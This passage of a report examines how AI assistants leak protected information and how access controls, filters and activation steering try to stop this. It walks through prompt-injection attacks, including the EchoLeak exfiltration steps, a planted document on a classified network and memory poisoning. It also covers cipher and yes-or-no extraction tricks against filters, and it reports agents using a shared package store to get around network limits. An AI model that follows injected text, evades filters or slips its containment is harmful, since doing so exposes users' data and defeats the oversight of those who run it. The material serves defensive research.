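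They then repeated each task without the sensitive memories and subtracted the rate at which the recipient guessed the fact anyway. Comparing the same request with and without the secret tests noninterference directly, but the test is limited because noninterference requires the difference to be zero for every possible reader, and Huang and colleagues tested only one. They scored only cases in which the task could be done without the sensitive fact. The table shows the share of those cases in which at least one of five replies leaked, first under an ordinary prompt and then under one that included an instruction not to overshare.

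| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferable, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Inferable, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, a forbidden-word check would have passed every reply from GPT-6.1 Sol, but the replies still revealed the fact in a quarter of cases. More reasoning before the reply did not consistently help, and neither did removing the condition's name from the memories. When a tax record listed insulin and glucose monitors but not diabetes, the recipient's first guess was right almost as often as before. Removing a codeword from C would probably be just as ineffective if the surrounding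 details stayed in the context.

Many of these leaks came from considerate requests that the task didn't need, such as asking for low-salt meals or a quiet room. The assistant could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without mentioning insulin. It could also ask the user before sending a revealing detail, but Ana's approval would not be enough for a hint about C.

### Replies to a group

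An assistant that replies to a group has to consider what each member may know. With 19 other people in a conversation and five private facts in the context, it has to get 95 combinations of person and fact right, and a mistake on any one of them is a leak.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 562 invented workplace conversations. The assistant spoke for one employee in a team of 20 and had notes from that person's private talks with colleagues. The notes mixed sensitive matters, such as health or immigration status, with practical constraints that the assistant needed. Each conversation ended with a legitimate question, for example about scheduling. Another model judged whether the answer revealed the sensitive matter, directly or by strong implication.

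Without special instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked information in 39% of the conversations, GPT-5.5 in 49%, and five smaller models with downloadable weights in 58–69%. An office with a closed network may choose one of the smaller models because it can run the model itself. That protects the data from the supplier, but the model can still leak it to colleagues.

To isolate the effect of the group, the researchers gave the models the same material but said only one person would see the reply. In both versions, a note said who should not learn the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14% of the private replies and 27% of the group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Only one of the seven models did slightly better with a group. The strictest privacy instructions cut the leak rates of both these larger models to about 9% on the full set, but also cut GPT-5.5's share of useful answers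 from 82% to 66%.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models separately who was in the conversation, who already knew the secret and who was allowed to hear it. The Llama models often lost track of the participants. The larger models usually kept track, but many of their leaks occurred in conversations where they had answered all three questions correctly. A model's correct explanation of who may read a document is therefore weak evidence that it won't leak the contents in its next message. The all-recipients rule from Bhatt and colleagues does not rely on the model's judgement.

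### Conversations between agents

If two people each have an agent, the agents may exchange messages that neither person reads. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain et al., 2026) simulated 4,410 such pairings. One agent represented a user with about 147 recorded facts and contacted another agent that played a role such as landlord or psychiatrist. A separate model had labelled which facts were appropriate to share for each task.

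The seven sending models, all open-weight, revealed on average about 1–5% of the facts they should have withheld. These rates are lower than the group results, but they measure the share of facts leaked rather than the share of conversations with a leak. If 100 of a user's facts are off limits for a task, a 4% rate means four leaks in a single conversation.

Some models leaked more in longer conversations. Without privacy instructions, leakage from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, rose from 1.6% after one turn to 4.9% after six, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%. Models that shared more of the facts a task required also shared more unneeded ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that capability and leakage rise together, but their data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that some models share more of everything. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked less than the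 two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models and also shared slightly less of what the task required.

Sensitive information can spread further when more agents work on a task. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) used 485 scenarios from *AgentLeak* (2026), a collection of 1,000 invented business tasks. In a typical task, the agents have access to 29 sensitive items but need only three. The researchers ran each scenario with its two original agents, then added agents without permission to see the protected information and recorded how often it reached one of the added agents.

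| Arrangement of agents | Scenarios in which a secret reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| The two original agents | 0%, because no agent was added |
| Seven, with one coordinator | 34–39% |
| Four to ten, all connected to each other | 43–48% |
| Seven, in a hierarchy | 50–52% |

Adding agents mainly changed who received the secret, while the share of scenarios with any leak stayed at 61–63%. No agent was malicious, and the secret spread mostly through routine handovers in which one agent described its task to the next.

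Leak rates depended heavily on the software, and the choice of model also mattered. In a comparison of eight packages for coordinating agents, all running the same model, the share of recorded events that exposed a protected value ranged from 0.3% to 43%. In the larger arrangements, secrets reached an added agent in 57–66% of scenarios with GPT-5 mini but only 9–12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Despite its low average, in the hierarchy Gemini passed on internal notes in 36% of cases and confidential strategy in 28%, though it rarely forwarded structured items such as account numbers. This is a problem for intelligence work because classified reports consist largely of similar narrative.

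Ogundoyin and Ikram then placed a filter between the agents. The filter looked up what each recipient was allowed to see, and it cut the share of unauthorised items that got through from 97% to 29%. Nearly all the remaining failures involved secrets the filter had not recognised in the text, so recognising a secret in prose was much harder than deciding who could read it.

They also looked for hidden leaks, but found no confirmed case in which a secret could be reconstructed from messages that didn't disclose it, and no reliable trace of a secret in the agents' behaviour. This doesn't contradict the recovery of numeric codes, because their test was much less sensitive. It used 33 simple features of each run, such as counts of tool calls, while Fairoze and colleagues trained a language model on thousands of replies from the model under attack. Their findings do suggest that, in everyday use,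 secrets mostly leak because an agent states them.

### From personal data to classified text

None of these studies used classified documents, and nearly all the people and secrets in them were invented. Classified text could be harder for a model to protect. A model can learn in training that a diagnosis is private, because ordinary writing contains plenty of evidence of this. But the model would need the label to know that a port's closure is Top Secret when its opening hours are public, since little in ordinary writing shows this.

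The limited evidence on whether explicit labels reduce leaks is discouraging. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of 1,182 cases for agents, includes 44 in which the sensitive item has a banner such as "CONFIDENTIAL" that names the role allowed to see it, followed by a prohibition. When the testers asked a follow-up question, only three of the ten agents leaked less often in these cases than in the others. The marked cases may have been harder, though, because the comparison did not use identical cases with and without the banner.

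The attack on numeric codes applies only partly to military secrets. Many of these have few possible values, such as a date, a grid reference or whether a port is open, and a decoder can choose among them. But a portion mark usually covers a paragraph rather than a single value, and nobody has shown that the method can recover a free-text secret. Real contexts also contain a lot of other material, which can make recovery harder. When Fairoze and colleagues placed a two-digit code in a long personal file with other numbers, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 but stayed at about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

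The likely readers also differ. Ben is a vetted colleague with no particular reason to train a decoder, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained his messages would have a reason to. It would also have expert knowledge of the region, hundreds of replies to compare and perhaps access to the same commercial model. The recipient in Huang and colleagues' tests had one reply and general knowledge, so that study could understate what such a service would learn.

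These differences also affect what a downgrade review can catch. An official who reads Ana's reply before it goes to Ben can strike out the advice about the road route, but can't see a pattern in word choice or length that only a trained decoder detects.

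## Instructions, training and filters that tell a model what to withhold

In the tests so far, researchers mostly told a model to protect a particular item, such as a code or a diagnosis. An access rule demands more, because the model has to work out who is asking, what that person may see, and which material a good answer would draw on before answering or refusing. Developers can write the rules into the prompt, train the model to apply them, or check its output instead.

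If every document is correctly labelled, ordinary software can compare labels without error, and there is little reason to give a model that job. But labels alone can't determine whether someone needs a document, because that depends on what they are working on. A report that someone may not read in full can also contain a sentence they may be told. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, argue that simple filtering by clearance can harm both performance and privacy. They want models to have "sensitivity awareness", the ability to follow an organisation's access rules.

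A model told what to withhold can disclose information to someone who is not authorized to have it, or refuse someone who is. A model that refuses every request never discloses anything, so a low disclosure rate means little unless the rate of wrongful refusals is also reported.

### Permissions written into the prompt

The simplest method is to state the user's permissions in the prompt and tell the model to respect them. *OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) tests this method with 40 types of workplace permission. Given an employee's role, permissions and request, the model decides whether to grant the request in full, in part or not at all. Medium-difficulty items combine three permissions, and hard items combine five. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports that even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, had difficulty when several rules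 interacted.

Klisura and colleagues reran the test on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The model's average score across the three possible decisions was 0.29 on easy items and 0.20 on hard ones. On the medium and hard items, it correctly identified none of the requests that deserved full access, because it mostly chose rejection. Adding a second step that checked the first against fixed rules raised the scores to only 0.38 and 0.25.

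Databases allow a cleaner test because a program can determine the right decision. A user asks a question in English, and the model either translates it into SQL, the standard database query language, or refuses. If a clerk may read employees' names but not their salaries, the model should refuse any query that uses the salary column. For their main experiment, Klisura and colleagues gave each of 233 databases four roles, ranging from unrestricted access to almost none. In one design, a single model made the decision and wrote the query. In another, a second model checked the first one's query against the policy. When the prompts contained no worked examples, adding the checker improved every model's results. On the simpler of two collections, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.60 to 0.87 for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B occasionally printed "Access Denied" and then wrote the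 query anyway.

Reliability fell as the policy grew. The two-model design had an F1 score of 0.90 with about 2,700 characters of rules and 0.69 with about 22,700, or roughly eight pages. The paper reports wrongful permit rates of 5.5% for short policies and 33% for long ones, and 40% for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with long policies. These percentages are doubtful, because the same table gives the two-model design a recall of 97% under long policies. If that figure refers to refusals, as the paper states, at most 3% of forbidden requests were permitted. But F1 fell in all three designs tested, and an office's classification guides, compartment lists and caveats could easily exceed eight pages.

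Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, ran a larger test with stronger models. A language model proposed roles for 53 databases and four specialists reviewed the roles, which produced 21,502 role-question pairs. The table shows violations and wrongful refusals as shares of all requests, with the three collections of databases ordered from easiest on the left to hardest on the right.

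| Model | Spider: violations | Spider: wrongful refusals | BIRD: violations | BIRD: wrongful refusals | LiveSQLBench: violations | LiveSQLBench: wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 10.5% | 0.7% | 17.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 2.1% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 35.3% | 3.8% |
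| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.9% | 0.5% | 56.2% | 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.1% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. About 76% of the LiveSQLBench requests were forbidden, so GPT-5's violations, which were 17.8% of all requests, could be as much as 23% of the forbidden ones. However, a violation doesn't always disclose restricted data. GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in each run of roughly 1,530 BIRD questions, but in 126 of them its query used only columns the user was allowed to read. The correct answer required forbidden columns, so the model should have refused instead of writing a query for a different question. In about 69 cases, at most 7% of the forbidden requests, its query used a forbidden column.

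Leaving the forbidden columns out of the prompt reduced violations for four of the five models in this comparison, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8% as it guessed the columns' names. The guesses could succeed because the columns were still in the database. A retrieval filter gives stronger protection because it keeps both the forbidden data and its description from the model.

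*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models as office agents, which act on requests as well as answering them. The models had to decide whether an organisation's records and policies permitted an ordinary request, and they behaved safely in 88.0% of cases. In a follow-up with six models, they carried out a restricted action 3.5% of the time when the records plainly ruled it out, and 10.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was missing. Of the 100 errors with missing evidence, 61 came from four privacy tasks, which required a complete count or a particular person's consent. Need-to-know decisions also often lack evidence. For example, an office may have no record of whether Ben's duties include the subject of A.

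### Training a model to check permissions first

Training can cut violations sharply, but the model may achieve this by refusing too much. Fei and Yang trained two open-weight models on examples of correct queries and refusals. On Spider, Llama-3-SQLCoder-8B's violations fell from 50% to 6% of requests, but its wrongful refusals rose from zero to 20%. Only about half the requests were permitted, so the trained model refused nearly two-fifths of the permitted ones. On BIRD, which was not in its training data, its violation rate was still 14%.

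Results also depend on how closely the test resembles the training. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained a system of two Llama 3.1 8B models to match requests with job roles. On questions adapted from an existing collection, the system allowed 16% of the requests it should have refused and refused 24% of the permitted ones. On synthetic questions, these rates were 3% and 2%.

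Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, make the permission check part of what the model writes. The software attaches permission labels to the user, the retrieved documents and the tools. The model then writes its output in this order:

1. It lists the labels that the question, documents and tools require.
2. It states which labels the user has.
3. It decides whether the user's labels cover the requirements.
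4. It answers or refuses, depending on that decision.

If Q, E and G are the labels required by the question, the documents and the tools, and U is the user's set of labels, the request should pass only if

Q ∪ E ∪ G ⊆ U

This is the same test that Landwehr's ordering applies to compartments. If both A and C are in the context of Ben's question, the model should write that C requires Top Secret/Iraq, note that Ben lacks that label, and refuse. Writing the check first means that the answer can depend on it:

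P(check, answer | input) = P(check | input) × P(answer | input, check)

Both factors are still probabilities, so the model can write a wrong check or ignore a correct one.

Li and colleagues trained three models to answer a question only when the user had all the required labels. The training examples paired questions with fully authorised users, users who had the wrong labels, and members of the public who had none. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, making them much smaller than today's leading assistants. In one test of 732 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each model answered at most one question when users had the wrong labels, but the smallest model answered 6.5% of the questions when users had no labels.

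Authorised users paid a modest price. Compared with ordinary training on the same tasks, accuracy ranged from slightly higher to ten percentage points lower.

The researchers also attacked the models with fixed tricks, persuasive rewrites by GPT-4o, and a program that kept revising its prompt in response to the model's replies. None of these succeeded on more than 0.27% of questions from users with the wrong labels, though one trick succeeded 9.1% of the time against the smallest model when the user had no labels. The revising program is a general attack tool that wasn't designed to defeat this permission check. When the researchers inserted a false "mismatch" into the check, refusals of permitted questions rose from 0% to 100%, which suggests that a specialised attack could try to make the model write a false "match". The reported results don't cover such an attack.

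For labelled documents, this method has a model make a comparison that software can make exactly. Software can also remove C and let the model answer Ben from A, whereas under the rule above the model refuses the whole request. The method is more useful for secrets in the weights, where there is no document to remove and the model has to recognise from the question which label applies. Developers could instead keep each security domain's knowledge in a separate adapter. If they use a written check, the software should hide it from Ben, because the list of required labels would reveal that C exists.

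### Steering the model's internal state

Two other methods leave the original weights alone and change the numbers a model computes as it reads. At each layer, or stage of the computation, the model represents the text as lists of several thousand numbers, called activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces noticeably different activations under different permissions. Their method, AAAC, uses these differences as follows:

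1. Before deployment, developers run sample questions for each permission class, such as Finance or Legal, and average the activations at a few middle layers. The average is called the anchor for that class.
2. When a user asks a question, the software measures the distance between its activations and the anchor for the user's class.
3. If the distance is small, the model answers normally. If it is very large, the software refuses.
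4. At distances in between, the software moves the activations towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the anchors of forbidden classes. The model then continues from the new position.

For an activation h, the new position is

h + α(c − h) − β Σ(f − h)

where c is the user's anchor and the sum runs over each forbidden anchor f. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. To see the effect with a single number, suppose the user's anchor is at 0, the only forbidden anchor is at 10 and the question's activation is at 6. The shift is 0.6 × (0 − 6) − 0.02 × (10 − 6) = −3.68, which moves the activation to 2.32, much closer to the permitted anchor.

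Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 11,000 invented questions for five company departments. The violation score was 0.005–0.009 with AAAC and 0.018–0.033 with the policy written into the prompt instead. The score counts restricted terms in the output, so it can miss a secret that the model paraphrases. Attack prompts, such as ones in which the user claimed another role, succeeded 8–10% of the time against AAAC and 28–31% of the time against the written policy. The tests covered only single questions. The researchers expect difficulty with overlapping permissions and with answers that combine several departments' material, which is a serious drawback for an office where Ben belongs to two compartments.

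Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, take this further by training a small correction for each permission level. They found that most of the change caused by permissions lies along a few directions. In one model, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 captured 80% of it. PERMIT therefore converts an activation h into a much shorter list z, adjusts that list and adds the resulting change back to h:

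z = Rh

new h = h + α Rᵀ(Wz + b − z)

The matrix R picks out the directions that matter for permissions, and W and b define the correction for the user's permission level. The software chooses W and b from the user's known permissions, so typing "I am an administrator" doesn't change which correction applies.

The test used medical-system records, with four roles and four permission levels for each role. With no control, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B leaked restricted information in about 97% of cases. With rules in the prompt, Llama leaked in 9.0% of cases and Qwen in 42.2%. PERMIT's better version reduced these rates to 0% and 2.5%, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.80 for the permitted information. When the researchers told Llama to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator, it leaked in 1.0% of cases with PERMIT and 14.0% with rules in the prompt.

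These attacks were also written in advance and not tuned to the defence. An attacker who knew about the steering could try thousands of phrasings and keep those that left the activations near the permitted anchor. Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and that stronger adaptive attackers may succeed, and they present it as an addition to existing access controls. The records also had clearly defined fields, such as a name or an address. Withholding one fact from a page of intelligence reporting could be much harder.

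### What an output filter can check

A filter checks each answer before the reader gets it, without changing the model. Simple filters search for forbidden words and miss paraphrases. A filter that uses a second model can assess meaning, but it cannot determine from the answer alone whether "the port is closed" came from C or from a newspaper. If developers also give it C and Ben's label, it can compare the answer with the source. But the filter then holds Top Secret text, so it has to run on a system cleared for it. Ben might also learn something from what the filter blocks, and it would still miss leaks that depend on patterns in ordinary wording.

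Filters work best when the output has a strict grammar. A database can determine exactly which columns an SQL query touches and reject the query if the user is not allowed to read one of them. Fei and Yang want this check to remain in the database no matter which model writes the queries. But even an exact check protects only the data specified in the rules. In one of their examples, a user who is not allowed to read salaries can still calculate them by multiplying hourly wages by hours worked.

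### The limits of judging meaning

A filter for ordinary prose has to determine what a text reveals to its reader. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM CENSORSHIP* that no filter can do this perfectly. Part of their argument concerns computer programs. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, and most classified reports aren't programs.

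Their argument about codes applies to any text:

1. A forbidden sentence is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it.
2. A capable model can write its answer in code when a user asks it to.
3. For any harmless sentence, there is some code in which it stands for a forbidden one.
4. A filter that has only the answer, and doesn't know which codes the reader uses, therefore cannot clear any sentence. It has to permit everything or block everything.

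Suppose Ben asks for the port's status with each letter moved three places along the alphabet. The assistant replies "forvhg", which means "closed", and a filter looking for statements about the port finds none.

The argument rules out a perfect filter of this kind, but an imperfect one can still stop many leaks. A simple cipher produces gibberish, which a filter can block without decoding it. A private codebook, in which "the weather is fine" means that the port is closed, produces normal prose, but somebody has to give the model the codebook. A filter that also reads the request may notice the codebook, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their result on codes doesn't cover such filters. They also leave out methods that inspect the model's internal state. The request for a code may come from a hostile document rather than from Ben. In 2023 models often made mistakes when encoding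 text, but tools that run code for the model largely remove that obstacle.

A user can also get a forbidden answer without a code, by asking for permitted parts and putting them together. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a malicious program whose separate functions look innocent. Documents E, F and G posed a similar problem, but here the parts come from a single secret. Suppose C gives the date on which the port will reopen, and Ben knows only that it falls within the next 32 days. He can ask whether a delivery is possible by day 16, then by day 8 or day 24, and keep halving the range. Since 2⁵ = 32, five yes-or-no answers identify the date. In the extreme case, two different permitted replies are enough to spell out any text, one bit per question. At eight bits per character, a 20-character line would take 160 questions.

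This attack works only if the user knows which questions to ask and the model has the secret each time. If the retrieval software never puts C in Ben's context, he will learn nothing about it even if he asks five thousand questions.

The strictest filter that Glukhov and colleagues propose lets the system send only replies from a fixed list approved by its designers, such as a notice that someone has requested a meeting. People can check every possible reply in advance. As with the forms that pass through a cross-domain guard, a choice among 16 replies carries at most 4 bits, plus whatever the system puts in any blanks. The office would also need to limit how many replies the assistant sends, because the bits add up. With these restrictions, the assistant would lose most of its usefulness.

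They would place such filters inside an access-control scheme adapted from Bell–LaPadula and a related model. The scheme blocks information flows between security levels by default, and a filter allows particular exceptions. In a classified office, a filter used this way would be helping to downgrade information, so it would need approval from an official with authority over that information.

### The case for a filter as one layer

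Ben is a colleague who makes most of his requests to do his job, and a model that leaks to him will usually state the secret outright. A filter can catch some of these plain disclosures whatever model the office uses, and it can keep a record for a security officer to review. The two-model results from Klisura and colleagues support using a separate check, at least for small models.

If a model wrongly discloses something on 1% of forbidden requests and a filter catches 90% of those disclosures, only 0.1% of forbidden requests result in a leak. This assumes the filter is equally good at catching every kind of mistake the model makes. If the filter is also a language model, it may misread the same hint and add little protection. A filter may also fail to recognise a secret in prose, as the one in Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests sometimes did. Combining different methods should help more. For example,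 a search for exact passages from C will catch copied text that a model misses.

### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose a large department's assistant receives 10,000 out-of-bounds requests a day and wrongly discloses something on 1% of them:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 disclosures a day

Over 250 working days, that makes 25,000 disclosures. A filter that caught nine in ten would still let 2,500 through. A 99% chance of a day without a disclosure would require an error rate of about one in a million.

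Testing can hardly establish a rate that low. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect score on the 732 questions that Li and colleagues used would be compatible with a rate of 0.4%, or about 41 disclosures a day. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million error-free trials, and the test requests would have to resemble real ones.

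Real requests may also include hostile ones, and an average over ordinary requests doesn't measure how often those succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one disclosure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Once a phrasing works, the attacker can reuse it or share it.

A mandatory control has to hold for every request, including those designed to defeat it. A label comparison can meet this standard if the labels are correct and the software works, because it applies the same rule however the user words the question. A model's average error rate measures only how often the model failed on the requests that testers happened to choose. This is why Bell and LaPadula asked for absolute rather than probabilistic assurance.

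Cleared people make mistakes too, and governments still let them judge who needs to know something. A model could reasonably help with that judgement on a system-high network, where there may otherwise be no need-to-know check. Stopping 99% of improper disclosures there would be a large improvement if the model didn't also refuse many legitimate requests. If the same model were the only barrier between Top Secret documents and users with Secret clearances, and it made 100 errors a day, each error could give a secret to someone not cleared for it.

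## Hostile instructions hidden in documents

An assistant reads emails, web pages and reports that strangers may have written, and it can follow an instruction hidden in any of them as if its user had typed it. This is called prompt injection. Even if Ben is honest and asks only about documents he is allowed to read, the assistant may use his access rights to carry out a stranger's instructions.

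### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases have a similar weakness. An attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C explains why language models have no equivalent fix.

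A model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Developers can put markers around a document, or train the model to ignore commands inside the markers. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model only learns a tendency to respond to them, which the right text can overcome. In David C's example, a model scores job applications for a recruiter, and hidden text in one CV gets the applicant approved for an interview.

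Strict separation would also make agents less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that an agent often has to learn to use software from its documentation, which means following instructions in a document. According to the paper, even how to define the separation precisely is an open question.

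Security engineers have long called the general problem the "confused deputy" problem, in which a person tricks a program into using rights that the person lacks. In Sandhu's example, Harry's text editor also misused Dick's rights, but Harry had to write a malicious program and get Dick to run it. With prompt injection, the attacker supplies only text to a program the office has approved, so inspecting the software for a Trojan horse would find nothing.

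Developers can fix an ordinary deputy by making it check the rights of whoever made the request. But an assistant's actions depend on everything in its context, so the software can't easily establish whose request the assistant is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and expects the risk to remain.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, showed in 2025 that the attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It told Microsoft in January, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

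The discoverers' account is Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In outline, the attack had four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email. Its instructions seemed to be meant for the employee, so Microsoft's detector for prompt injection let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about some office matter. The email covered many such topics, so the search retrieved it and put it in the context beside internal documents.
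3. The model followed the email, chose the most sensitive information in the context and wrote it into a web address in its reply.
4. The employee's browser tried to load that address as a picture, and the request carried the information to the outsider's server.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. Copilot's permission checks worked, because the employee was entitled to read every document it retrieved. The problem was that an outsider's text could direct what happened to an insider's documents, as with Bob's message to Alice in the scenario from Bhatt and colleagues.

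The last step depended on gaps in ordinary software. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, and its web page was supposed to load pictures only from approved addresses. If either protection had been complete, the secret would have stayed inside the organisation even though the model had followed the instructions in the email.

EchoLeak was a demonstration, and nobody is known to have used it for theft. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and a later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also records no exploitation in the wild. Ravia's company sells protection against such attacks, but Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, counts similar attacks on a dozen other products. Willison says three conditions together make these attacks possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out.

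### A planted document on a classified network

Suppose the office's Secret network holds A, B and D, and both analysts have accounts on it. The Iraq team, which includes Ana and Ben, shares a folder labelled Secret/Iraq. The assistant has the permissions of whoever is using it.

A foreign intelligence service publishes a trade report, H, containing hidden instructions. The report is public, so it is correctly labeled Unclassified. The office wants news about the port, so it copies H up to the Secret network through a data diode. Bell–LaPadula and noninterference both permit this because they protect only secrecy and don't require text from lower levels to be trustworthy.

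Ben then asks for a comparison of Iraqi and Chinese shipping. Retrieval puts A, B and H in the assistant's context, and Ben is allowed to read all three. The instructions in H lead the assistant to save a summary of B in the Iraq team's folder. The next day Ana, who isn't admitted to the China compartment, opens the folder and reads the summary.

Ben's session has the combined label Secret/Iraq, China, so software that tracks this label and forbids writing down will refuse to save anything from the session in a Secret/Iraq folder. Software that checks only Ben's account will allow the save, because he files notes there every day. If the folder belongs to colleagues who have Ben's label but no need to know what is in B, even the rule against writing down permits the save. To stop it, the software would have to apply B's list of permitted readers to the summary as well.

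The service that wrote H can't open the folder, so it learns nothing from this without help from someone with an account on the network. An insider could also plant the document without the foreign service, so that colleagues' assistants would fetch material that the insider's own account can't open. Even without an insider, text from B now carries the wrong label. H can also do harm without leaking anything, by leading the assistant to tell Ben that a closed port is open.

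Deleting H may not end the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which hostile text from a document or website got into the app's saved memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. On a classified network, hostile text saved in the memory of Ben's assistant could make it keep sending out his conversations long after an administrator had deleted H, although the conversations would need a destination inside the network.

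### What an air gap and read-only access leave open

The air gap stops EchoLeak at its fourth step, when Ben's browser requests an address the model wrote, because the network has no route to the attacker's server. The first three steps need no internet connection once the hostile text is inside, so the assistant can still misuse Ben's rights within the network. F5's *IL5/6 won't save you* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells filters for AI traffic, makes the same argument about Pentagon pilot programs. Accreditation at Impact Level 5 or 6 protects the network and its data, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, which reaches the model through text the network has accepted.

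Willison's third condition can be met even inside the air gap, because the way out can be any place where someone not entitled to see a document can read what the assistant wrote, such as a shared folder, a team playbook or a common log. Services that several compartments share can also connect them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate test environments used a shared store of software packages to communicate and to get around limits on their network access. No hostile document was involved; the designers had restricted direct connections but overlooked that agents could use the shared store in this way.

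An air gap makes the attack harder to prepare. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, and that their failed attempts can reveal them to anyone monitoring the system. H's author cannot see whether an attempt worked, so cannot use the results to refine it. But if the Secret network uses a model that is also sold publicly, the author can test the attack on the public version first. The test would be imperfect, because the classified assistant has different instructions, tools and documents.

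Another common precaution is read-only access, which lets the assistant search and read but not save, send or change anything, so it couldn't put the summary of B in the Iraq folder. F5 objects that a read-only assistant can still disclose what it has read. Disclosing B to Ben does no harm, because he is allowed to read it. The leak happens if Ben does the writing himself, pasting the reply into the Iraq folder without noticing that one sentence came from B. The instructions in H can make this more likely by getting the assistant to include the China material in a reply that looks like a note about Iraq.

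Some actions that seem to be reading also send information. In EchoLeak, a request for a picture was enough to send data out, so Copilot didn't need permission to send email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports a similar flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Developers had let it run a simple network test without asking the user, and hostile text in a code file could make it use that test to send out passwords and keys. Read-only access therefore protects an office only to the extent that the office knows everything the surrounding software does with the model's output, including what that software saves in memory and caches.

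### Whether the flaw can be removed

In the NCSC post, David C considers it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. But developers can make attacks less likely and limit the damage. The post recommends ordinary software limits on what the assistant can do, and warns against products that promise to stop the attack completely. Lists of forbidden phrases help little, because an attacker can endlessly reword the text. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

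OpenAI also conceded that December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture is based on how models read text and on a long record of broken defences, first in image recognition and then in language models. A model built to process instructions and data separately might avoid this problem, but nobody has shown how to build one that provably does so and stays useful.

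David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. On the Secret network, the rule would stop the planted document completely, because once H entered Ben's context, the assistant would have only the rights of a member of the public and could no longer open A or B. But Ben would also lose the comparison he asked for, and the news is copied up so that it can be combined with secret reports. Designs that track labels through an agent's work try to preserve more of this usefulness.

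### How often attacks succeed

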